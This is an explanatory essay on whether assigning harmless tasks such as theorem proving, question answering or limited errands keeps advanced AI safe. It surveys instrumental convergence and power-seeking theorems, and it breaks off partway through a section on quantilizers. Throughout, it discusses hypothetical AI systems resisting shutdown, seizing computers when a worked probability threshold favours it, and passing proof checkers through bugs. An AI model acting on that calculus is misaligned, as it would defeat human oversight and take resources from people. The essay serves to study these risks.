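# Making advanced AI safe by giving it harmless, absorbing tasks

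## What does it mean to make an AI safe by choosing its task?

Some AI safety proposals are meant to keep a very capable system from causing serious harm by choosing what it works on. People give the system a job that looks harmless, such as answering questions, explaining data, proving theorems or running one small errand, and expect the system to be harmless too.

Theorem proving is the clearest example. Suppose an AI is far better at mathematics than any person, and people ask it only for proofs. They type in a statement in a formal language, the system returns a proof in the same language, and a proof checker (a program, such as Lean, that verifies each step of a formal proof) accepts or rejects it. Mathematicians gain a new theorem if the checker accepts the proof, and a rejected proof wastes only some electricity. The system doesn't run power stations or talk to voters, so it is hard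 to see how it would cause harm.

Much of this set-up already exists. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof fills about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain and use Lean and its mathematical library, published a joint certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of them had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Rubinstein's working draft of a version for human readers, dated November 22, ran to 265 pages and still relied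 on the Lean code for the central inequality.

The certificate covers only the proof. It doesn't show what the system that produced the proof would do with ten times the computing power, or how it would behave if someone tried to switch it off halfway through. Discussing these questions requires some vocabulary.

### Agents, goals and instrumental pressure

An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on some outcome. Agency comes in degrees and can be very slight. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) count a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) has no such preference if its designers train it only to fit the data, but it gains one if they give one category double weight.

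A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with another goal. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine sent to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling its off-switch helps it get the coffee. Getting the coffee is the final goal, and staying switched on is instrumental. The machine can have this instrumental goal without a survival instinct, as long as it can predict what would make it fail.

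Instrumental pressure is the degree to which a task gives an agent reasons to adopt instrumental goals that its users do not want. A simple subtraction captures the idea. Let V stand for how well the agent can expect to do on its final goal if it acts as well as it can, and let r be something it might acquire, such as a second computer or a guarantee against shutdown. Then:

pressure towards r = V(with r) − V(without r) − cost of getting r

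with the cost measured on the same scale as V. When the result is positive, the agent has a reason to get r. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard definition of the value of information, which has the same shape: how well the best decisions turn out with the information, minus how well they turn out without it. Information that could never change a decision is therefore worth nothing to the agent. Extra computers work the same way. A task creates no pressure to acquire them if they could not improve the result by more than they cost. The formula is an idealisation, of course, since a real system may not weigh its options so neatly, or at all.

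Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system attempts something, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a theorem prover, the score might be 1 when the checker accepts a proof and 0 when it doesn't. A general-purpose model is a single model trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task; the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) page lists writing, coding, translating and generating images. Claude is a general-purpose model, and asking it only for a proof doesn't turn it into a specialised mathematics system.

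### Five proposals

| Proposal | What the AI does | Why people thought it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Limited task | Does a job with a stopping point, a time limit or a cap on how much success counts | Once the job is done, more power adds nothing |
| Absorbing task | Puts all its effort, possibly for ever, into something harmless | A busy or contented system has little to gain from interfering with people |
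| Oracle AI | Answers questions and takes no other action | It can affect the world only through the people who read its answers |
| Tool AI and its non-agentic successors | Computes and displays results, options or probabilities, and leaves every action to people | The system pursues nothing, so it has no reason to seek power |
| Mathematics-only AI | Proves theorems or calculates, with outputs and perhaps training data confined to mathematics | Theorems are not about people, and a program can check the answers |

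*Chaining the evil genie* illustrates the case for limited tasks with an AI that has a paperclip factory and the goal of building exactly one paperclip. Such an AI might be able to subjugate humanity, but it would have little reason to, because the factory can already make the paperclip. More generally, the designer gives credit for each paperclip only up to some number X, so conquering the world can never be worth more than X. In *Limited AGI*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that a system with a small job may need only modest powers. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* is stricter and counts a goal as a task only if there is no series of plans, each using more effort than the last, that the agent would rank as better and better. Even then, some process inside the system might be open-ended, such as one that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible".

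Absorbing tasks rest on a different hope, that a system can be too occupied or too well satisfied to harm anyone. Bostrom uses one obvious candidate, calculating the digits of pi without end, as a warning. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a recent, related idea. If an AI wants something its developers can easily provide, such as a high score from the program that grades its work, they would provide it for as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. The AI would then have less to gain by taking over. The post accepts that this would not hold once such systems were vastly more powerful than humanity.

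The fullest early treatment of oracle AI, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Oracles were attractive partly because they seemed to postpone the harder problem of giving an AI human-compatible values. Sarma and Hay (2017) report in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that some researchers hoped to use an oracle before anyone had solved that problem, and then ask it for help.

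Tool AI goes further and is meant to have no goals. Its most developed successor is the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues, which builds theories to explain data and then estimates how probable an answer to a question is. For the mathematics-only row, Sarma and Hay describe computer algebra systems, which compute integrals and solve equations, as primitive "domain-specific oracles".

### What a restriction can act on

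These proposals restrict different parts of a system. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars: the actions open to a system, its drive towards goals, and its intelligence, which includes what it knows. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so taking away any one would remove most of the danger. A restriction can therefore act on what the system can output, what it aims at or what it knows. This list needs two additions to cover proposals about tasks: when the system stops and how people trained it.

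"It only does mathematics" could describe any of the five. If it describes the aim, the agent pursues only theorems, but that doesn't limit its knowledge or its reach. The agent might still know a great deal of chemistry and have an email account, and it would have reason to use both if they led to more theorems.

The subject of a task also does not determine when the work ends. In pure mathematics, a request to prove one particular theorem ends when the proof is found. Unless somebody sets a time limit, a request for as many theorems as possible never ends, and neither does the search for a proof that does not exist.

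Restrictions on output can be very tight. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes a theorem prover whose proofs go only to a proof checker. The checker reports a single bit indicating whether it received a correct proof, then discards the proof, so nobody reads anything the system wrote. The system can only give the answer that the question already determined or fail to answer. The same arrangement works for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly confirm a "yes" given the right supporting evidence. Its advantage is that the limit holds whatever the system's goals and however much it knows, as long as the checker and the computer around it are sound.

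Few people use a mathematical AI this way. In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which staff asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not settle it that time but found a different result, offered to write the findings up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check them. The advice was sensible and the task was entirely mathematical, but the output channel, meaning everything through which a system can affect the world, included advice in English about what people should do next.

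Knowledge is harder to restrict. A computer algebra system contains no information about its users, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could keep more capable systems narrow by training them on limited data, or by distilling them from a general model (training a small model to reproduce part of what a larger one can do). But Yudkowsky suspects that skill in one domain often derives from more general skill, so it may be difficult to get the narrow skill without the general one. Sarma and Hay also worry that a larger AI could exploit flaws in a narrow mathematical component to give people answers that are hard to verify. The component's lack of information about people would not prevent this.

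Two provers could produce the same proof after different training. One might have learned only from formal proofs. The other might have started as a general-purpose model trained on a large share of everything people have written, with reinforcement learning on proofs only at the end. Bengio and colleagues hold that a model trained purely to predict human text is not goal-directed, and that later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, typically make it so. If they are right, how a system was trained matters much more than which topics it covers.

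Earlier work on oracles focused on output. Sarma and Hay list five controls from that literature: locking the machine away, removing its means of acting physically, allowing only yes-or-no answers, running it inside a simulated world, and resetting it after each question so that it cannot manipulate its users over a long period. None of these changes what the oracle aims at. The term "oracle" does not imply a particular aim either. *Oracle AI*, a wiki article by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, covers both agents whose goal is to answer questions and programs that have no goals.

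### The task people assign and the goal a system learns

People have less direct control over the aim than over the other four. They choose a task and a training procedure, and the system ends up with whatever tendencies that training produces.

An agent trained on one task can learn a different goal from the one intended. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and crossed the level, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They distinguished this from incompetence, where the agent dies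 or gets stuck. The agent was still skilled at the game, but it didn't pursue the intended goal because getting the coin and going to the end had earned exactly the same reward during training.

This is a small agent in a toy world, and "goal" here is shorthand for the description that best fits its behaviour. The word doesn't imply that the agent has plans. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Encouragingly, more varied training brought the learned goal back to the assigned one. But the designers had to know to vary the coin's position. Knowing what to vary is easy in CoinRun and might not be in a system that reads and writes about everything.

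A theorem prover can also go wrong if its reward doesn't match the task. People want a proof, but training rewards whatever the checker accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) traces at least three proofs claimed for one AI prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, to a bug in older versions of Lean that let a command report success when Lean's core had verified no theorem. These cases show that a checker can accept output that doesn't prove the intended theorem, but they don't establish that the prover had learned to look for bugs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists other ways to pass the checker without proving the intended theorem, such as replacing it with a trivial one of the same name.

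Stating the goal in an instruction does not guarantee that a model will pursue it as intended, either. Conitzer points out that a prompt is only one influence on a language model's output. A model trained to complete every objective it receives might put off an instruction to shut down quickly until it had finished its secondary work, and might make large changes in the world along the way.

The choice of a harmless task affects safety only through what it does to the system that carries it out. The subtraction above doesn't include the subject of the work. It depends on whether more computing power, time or influence over people would improve the result by the standard the system has in fact learned, and on how hard it would be for the system to get them. Some restrictions might reduce the benefit. Others might leave the benefit unchanged but make it harder to obtain, which is useful for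 as long as the obstacle holds. Which of the five restrictions reduce instrumental pressure, and which only change the subject matter?

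## Why might an AI with a harmless task still seek power?

The best-known argument against relying on harmless tasks is a story in which people ask a very capable machine to settle the Riemann hypothesis. More computing power would help, so the machine takes over the Earth's resources and turns them, and everyone on Earth, into computers. It could do this without any ill will towards people, because the problem is hard and the machine has no reason to leave the planet as it is.

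The story is usually credited to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, though the evidence for that is second-hand. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) credit him in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, but they cite the 2009 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook and nothing by Minsky himself. The idea is older than that edition, since Yudkowsky discussed a version in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) in which the machine uses up the whole solar system. Minsky may well have thought of it first, but a textbook citation can't establish when he did or how he worded it.

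Bostrom retold the solar-system version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he applied the same reasoning to an AI that only calculates digits of pi, in a passage that *Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, quotes. Such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. Humans are certainly physical resources and might be threats. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, didn't involve seizing resources, but the reasoning behind the solar-system story doesn't depend on that theorem.

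### From chess robots to theorem provers

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm, using a chess robot as his example. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk, includes his response to another speaker, who had ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that even those could do harm.

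The chess robot has the same reason as Russell's coffee-fetching machine to stop people switching it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed this argument, while members of some audiences had stood up and screamed at him. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It also has reason to spread copies of itself out, so that losing one matters less. It would still protect the original, because it can be surer of its own commitment to chess than of the copies' commitment.

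Bostrom turned this into two general claims in 2012. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals would help with many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers often group these together as power.

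For a single theorem prover, the argument needs four premises:

1. Planning: the system chooses actions by predicting their effects.
2. Knowledge: it knows enough about the world to see that computers, people and its own off-switch affect whether it gets a proof.
3. Unrestricted means: it cares about the proof, and nothing else it cares about is weighty enough to rule out harmful ways of getting it.
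4. Opportunity: it has a workable way to gain power, and the gain is worth the cost and the risk.

If all four conditions hold, the system has sufficient reason to seize power, even though theorems are harmless. The argument fails for any system where at least one condition doesn't hold.

Each of these premises can fail. Plenty of technology does its job without planning, and Gallow asks why smart technology must be different, although he then grants for the sake of argument that it would have desires. A theorem prover that didn't know the physical world existed wouldn't know it could gain power there. The premise that an agent would use any means to reach its goal can fail if the agent also values other things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with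 it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Giving an agent a small task doesn't by itself limit the means it would use. An agent with a single small theorem to prove still satisfies this premise if it would do anything to make that proof more likely.

An AI may lack a useful opportunity to seek power more often than the story suggests. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Acquiring better technology and more resources would only delay the milk. An agent may also be unable to find an option that exists. Turner and colleagues point out that each of their readers could take some course of action that picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that those readers have the power to win. A weak system may likewise have many ways to seize computers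 but be unable to find them.

### When seizing computers pays

A small calculation shows how these premises interact. Suppose an AI has one theorem to prove and cares about nothing else. On its own computers it will succeed with probability p0. If it seizes a much larger set of machines, it will succeed with probability p1. The seizure works with probability q, and if it fails, people switch the AI off and there is no proof. Carrying on is worth p0 and attempting the seizure is worth q × p1, so the attempt pays when:

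q > p0 / p1

| Theorem | Chance of a proof on its own computers (p0) | Chance on seized computers (p1) | Seizing pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.99 | about 0.91 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Suppose the AI thinks an attempt to seize power has a one in two chance of success. With the easy theorem, an attempt would cut its chance of finding a proof from 90% to just under 50%, so it doesn't try. With the hard theorem, the same attempt would raise its chance from 1% to 25%, so it has reason to try. The AI is equally able and single-minded in both cases, and both theorems are in number theory, so the difference comes only from how hard the theorem is.

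Greater capability has two effects that partly offset each other. It raises q, because an attempted seizure is more likely to succeed. It also raises p0, because the system is a better prover, so it may have less need for extra machines on any given theorem. This reduced need is reassuring only if people keep giving the system the same theorems. They are more likely to give a stronger prover problems the last one couldn't solve, which lowers p0 again while q stays high.

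If the AI could simply return to work after a failed attempt, the attempt would be worth q × p1 + (1 − q) × p0. This is more than p0 if the attempt has any chance of success and the seized machines would help at all. The threshold in the table therefore exists only because people can notice a failed seizure and respond to it.

A system might also have some aversion to seizing things. An aversion of strength c, measured in the same units as the chance of a proof, lowers the value of an attempt by c. If c is at least p1 − p0, the system gains nothing by attempting a seizure, even one that is certain to work. This threshold is 0.09 for the easy theorem and 0.49 for the hard one. An aversion strong enough to prevent seizures during routine work may therefore be too weak for the problems people most want solved.

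The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that an agent pursues a goal by maximising the probability of achieving it. A real system may not pursue its goal this way. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither the probabilistic account nor its main rival supports the alarming version of the thesis.

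### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Other researchers have tried to replace examples with proofs. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares present an early model in which an agent allocates resources among regions of the world. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that results from models like this depend on specific rules for how each region changes and how resources produce more resources, so they give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

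Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems using Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state the agent visits. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

In a simple example, an agent can shut itself down permanently, or it can stay on and settle in either state A or state B. The three final states (off, A and B) have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order. A patient agent, one that cares about its long-run average reward, will end up in the state with reward 3. That state is "off" in two of the six possible orders and A or B in the other four, so staying on is optimal twice as often as shutting down. If an agent that stays on could settle in any of 99 states, shutting down would be optimal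 in only 1% of the possible orders.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action contain a copy of the futures open after another action, with the states relabelled, and no other action leads into either set. If you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the other action is. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions. They also prove that patient agents tend not to end up in any one particular resting state. Shutdown is a resting state from which the agent can reach no other, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

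At one point in Pac-Man, for example, the player will die immediately by going left but can reach thousands of different long-run outcomes by going elsewhere. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, including very strange ones unlike the usual score, the optimal policy is not to go left.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

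Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The formula averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot affect, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

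The result is not a tautology, because the optimal action is not always the one that leads to more power in this sense. In one of the paper's environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and most real tasks are only partly observable. The paper conjectures that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but it states that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

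### Why "most goals" does not settle one task

Even a perfect theorem about most reward functions wouldn't settle how an agent behaves under one that somebody chose. In the six-order example, a designer who assigns the 3 to "off" has built an agent that shuts itself down, even though four of the six orders favour staying on.

Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of possible swaps that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

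Thorstad also argues against counting states at all. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state might correspond to some internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Perhaps agents would go in, in which case developers have an easy way to neutralise them. Or perhaps a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same and value it no more than being off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which seems more plausible. But if it is right, the number of states isn't a good guide to behaviour, so counting them can't show that agents will avoid ordinary shutdown either.

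The best defence of the theorems is that designers don't fully control which goal a system learns. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level when its designers wanted it to get the coin. If training produces a goal that is only close to the intended one, it matters whether most similar goals favour seeking power. Turner and colleagues say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. This defence is reasonable, but it requires knowing which goals a training process tends to produce, and the theorems contain no model of training. Counting reward functions also doesn't provide the quantities from the worked example that are useful for assessing a theorem prover: how much the extra machines would help, how likely a seizure is to succeed, and what else the system has learned to care about.

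### Gallow's critique

Gallow objects to the argument on different grounds. He grants that a superintelligent agent's desires might be anything, then works out how little we can infer from this about its behaviour.

Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that resources would be valuable to an agent that had them, and that trying to get them would be rational. The first can be true even if the second is false. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and he might well fail. People who say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power often establish the first claim and then assume the second. In the worked example, p1 − p0 measures how useful the seized computers would be once the AI had them, and the threshold on q determines whether trying to seize them is rational.

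Next he draws the agent's desires at random. Every possible world has the same expected appeal to the agent, and its actual appeal is equally likely to be above or below that level. How much the agent likes one world is independent of how much it likes another. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, such as seizing the computers and carrying on, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

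When there are three or more acts to choose from, the agent does become more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. The value it gives an act is an average over the possible outcomes, so an act with many possible outcomes is rarely the best or the worst option. If the random desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's value is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.58 for three equally likely ones. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance, and suspects that enhancing one's own intelligence leaves more to chance.

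When a decision has several stages, an agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires, at least in many simple cases, which supports that item on Bostrom's list. It is also biased towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. The agent will take today's prize only if it is better than every later one, so it will probably wait.

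Gallow shows that a bias towards having more choices later is different from a survival instinct. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if it survives. An agent with random desires is biased towards roulette because it offers more possible choices later. Gallow also doubts that eliminating humanity would give an agent more choices, since other deliberating agents tend to force more decisions.

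Gallow's result depends much on one modelling decision. Earlier formal models usually let an agent have preferences only about outcomes. Gallow's agent can also have preferences about the acts that lead to them, so an AI that calculates pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations. He is right that nobody should rule this out in advance. But if an agent's preferences about acts are random, it will almost inevitably be as likely to choose one of two acts as the other. That assumption is a poor match for a system whose training rewarded only accepted proofs. Gallow acknowledges that training for a task probably makes a desire to do the task more likely than the alternatives, but he sets the point aside. His critique seriously weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence with unknown goals. It weakens the worked example much less, since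 the goal there is known and the odds depend on q.

### Replies and further objections

Tarsney's paper is the most developed reply. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery another does and extends the range in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose the larger position. It will even accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to get there. The choice between carrying on with the task and seizing computers has this structure.

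Survival fits the pattern fairly well. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which gives the same result as being destroyed, so surviving rarely takes away any of its options. Computing power, money and energy fit if they improve the agent's chances of success whatever its goal is. Gallow objects that under some definitions of power, the claim that power is useful becomes trivial, since no one is worse off for having an ability that has no drawbacks. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but thinks they are interesting partly because of what they imply about the sacrifices and risks an agent would accept.

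He acknowledges that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one position rarely includes every possibility another offers. He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The proof contrasts agents that are easy to please with agents that are hard to please. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second position lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster is certain to succeed in the first position and succeeds with probability 11/12 in the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets it with probability 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second. Which position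 gives an agent more power here depends entirely on its goal.

Gallow's point about caring how one reaches an outcome also applies here. Tarsney's agents care only about final outcomes, but he agrees that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might refuse even a clear gain in power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so agents might still tend to seek power overall. That assumption is hard to defend for a system that people have deliberately trained to respect limits.

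More recent work is divided. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow by deriving an incentive directly from premises about an agent's persistence, with no assumption about how goals are distributed. If the derivation works, it avoids the objection about random desires. But it gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and the paper concedes that this yields "an incentive, not a prediction". *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow had largely upheld. If that argument is right, a theorem prover might have less reason to resist retraining, but it would have just as much use for extra computers.

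How much this matters in practice depends partly on how much power is within reach. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects were already very good or the downsides of seeking power were very large. In a world with many powerful actors, where bids for power are risky and close off other things an agent might want, his results predict much less. In the worked example, such a world keeps q low, but q would have to be below 2% to deter an AI with a hard theorem.

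Thorstad's remaining objection is about degree. He argues that instrumental convergence would lead to the end of humanity only if AI systems wanted power so much that they found it acceptable to permanently disempower humanity. Wanting some power isn't enough, since nearly everyone does. He doubts that systems with a good grasp of human morality would be so single-minded. As an illustration, he told GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

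This shows that the model could identify the right answer, which is somewhat reassuring because older stories often assumed that a machine would follow its instructions far too literally. It is weak evidence about what a system would do after long training on rewards for results, when it had a real opportunity and nobody was asking about its ethics. A prover could also cause a good deal of trouble well short of catastrophe. Taking over a university's computing cluster for a month, for example, would not threaten humanity and would require a much weaker motive than the one Thorstad finds implausible.

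## Does a limited task remove the pressure?

An AI with an easy theorem to prove gains little by seizing computers. But Nate Soares argued in a talk at Google that a job with a clear finish can still give an AI a reason to try. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. The transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water.

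Soares imagines Mickey writing a program to make the broom fill the cauldron. The program scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and the broom looks for the action with the highest expected score. The task seems limited because extra water earns nothing once the cauldron is full, but the broom can never be completely certain that it is full. The cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean that the water must stand slightly above the brim.

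Suppose carrying a few buckets gives a 0.999 chance of a full cauldron, and a drastic plan, such as enchanting a thousand more brooms and barring the workshop door, gives a 0.9999 chance. A maximiser (an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score) chooses the drastic plan for a gain of 0.0009. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off early, because that would lower its expected score.

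Limiting the task does help. However much power the broom gains, it can add at most 0.001 to a score that already stands at 0.999, so a very small penalty would outweigh that gain. But Mickey's program includes no penalties, so a broom that maximises its score will act on any gain, however tiny. In Soares's version of what Mickey really wants, a flooded workshop scores −10 and a death scores −1,000,000. If the program included just the flood penalty, enchanting a thousand brooms would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a flood by less than 9 in 100,000.

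This matters for anyone who hopes to build a task-directed AI, which *taskagi open problems* describes as a system that carries out short-term goals chosen by its users and leaves long-term strategy to them. Such a system could check with its users before and during a task, which should need only limited space, time and effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* counts oracles as one type. Another type would know enough about the material world to invent, for example, nanotechnology, but would model human minds very little or not at all. All of them still need a way to avoid trying too hard. Arbital treats a properly limited goal as a start, because it would make further safety features easier to add.

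### Settling for good enough

One way to keep an agent from trying too hard is to make it a satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, both plans for the cauldron qualify, so the extra 0.0009 no longer gives the broom a reason to enchant more brooms, but it has no reason to avoid doing so either. A satisficer that tries simple plans first and takes the first acceptable one will carry buckets, but the definition doesn't specify how a satisficer searches or which acceptable plan it chooses.

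In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes a satisficer from a maximiser with a capped score. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips is satisfied once it is 90% sure it has built ten. A capped maximiser might keep counting its paperclips over and over to be a little surer that it has enough.

Armstrong then argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could easily meet its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser can be expected to do at least as well as a satisficer with the same goal, because it never passes up a better option. If rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out a complicated plan, the satisficer could therefore reach its target more easily by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self.

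A satisficer can sometimes meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. A reader of Armstrong's post proposed a game show in which Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she can expect only 8.5 on average. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which would raise her average to exactly nine.

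Other readers found gaps in this argument. A satisficer that already expects to reach its target has no need to change. Sally could also commit to a whole strategy before the toss without rewriting anything, although she would then play just as a maximiser does. One reader suggested an agent that scores 1 if it expects between eight and eleven paperclips and 0 otherwise, which would give it a good reason not to turn into something that makes as many as possible. Armstrong replied that this is a maximiser with a bounded score. If so, it has the same problem as the broom.

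Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers. His argument doesn't fully support this, because it shows that becoming a maximiser is often an acceptable plan for a satisficer, but not that the satisficer would choose it over all the other acceptable plans. The Arbital page *soft optimizer* makes the more careful claim that satisficing is not stable, because a satisficer would accept building another satisficer but may just as readily accept building a maximiser.

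Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to laziness in *Can we just make it lazy?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a person who hates work and sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind to do it all. A lazy superintelligence might do the same, or might cure its own laziness if doing so took little enough effort.

Whether a lazy AI would build another AI to do its task depends on which option takes less effort. If the task is carrying water, building another AI is far more work, so it would carry the water itself. Proving a theorem might take years, so handing it to another AI could easily be less work, especially for a system that can start one with a single command. Laziness is therefore a better safeguard on small jobs, which were less worrying to begin with.

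### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a way to make strange plans unlikely even when they score well. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her idea, the quantilizer. It needs a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these by expected score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of them at random, in proportion to the original weights. This leads to a simple bound:

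chance that the quantilizer picks an action ≤ (chance under the trusted distribution) / q

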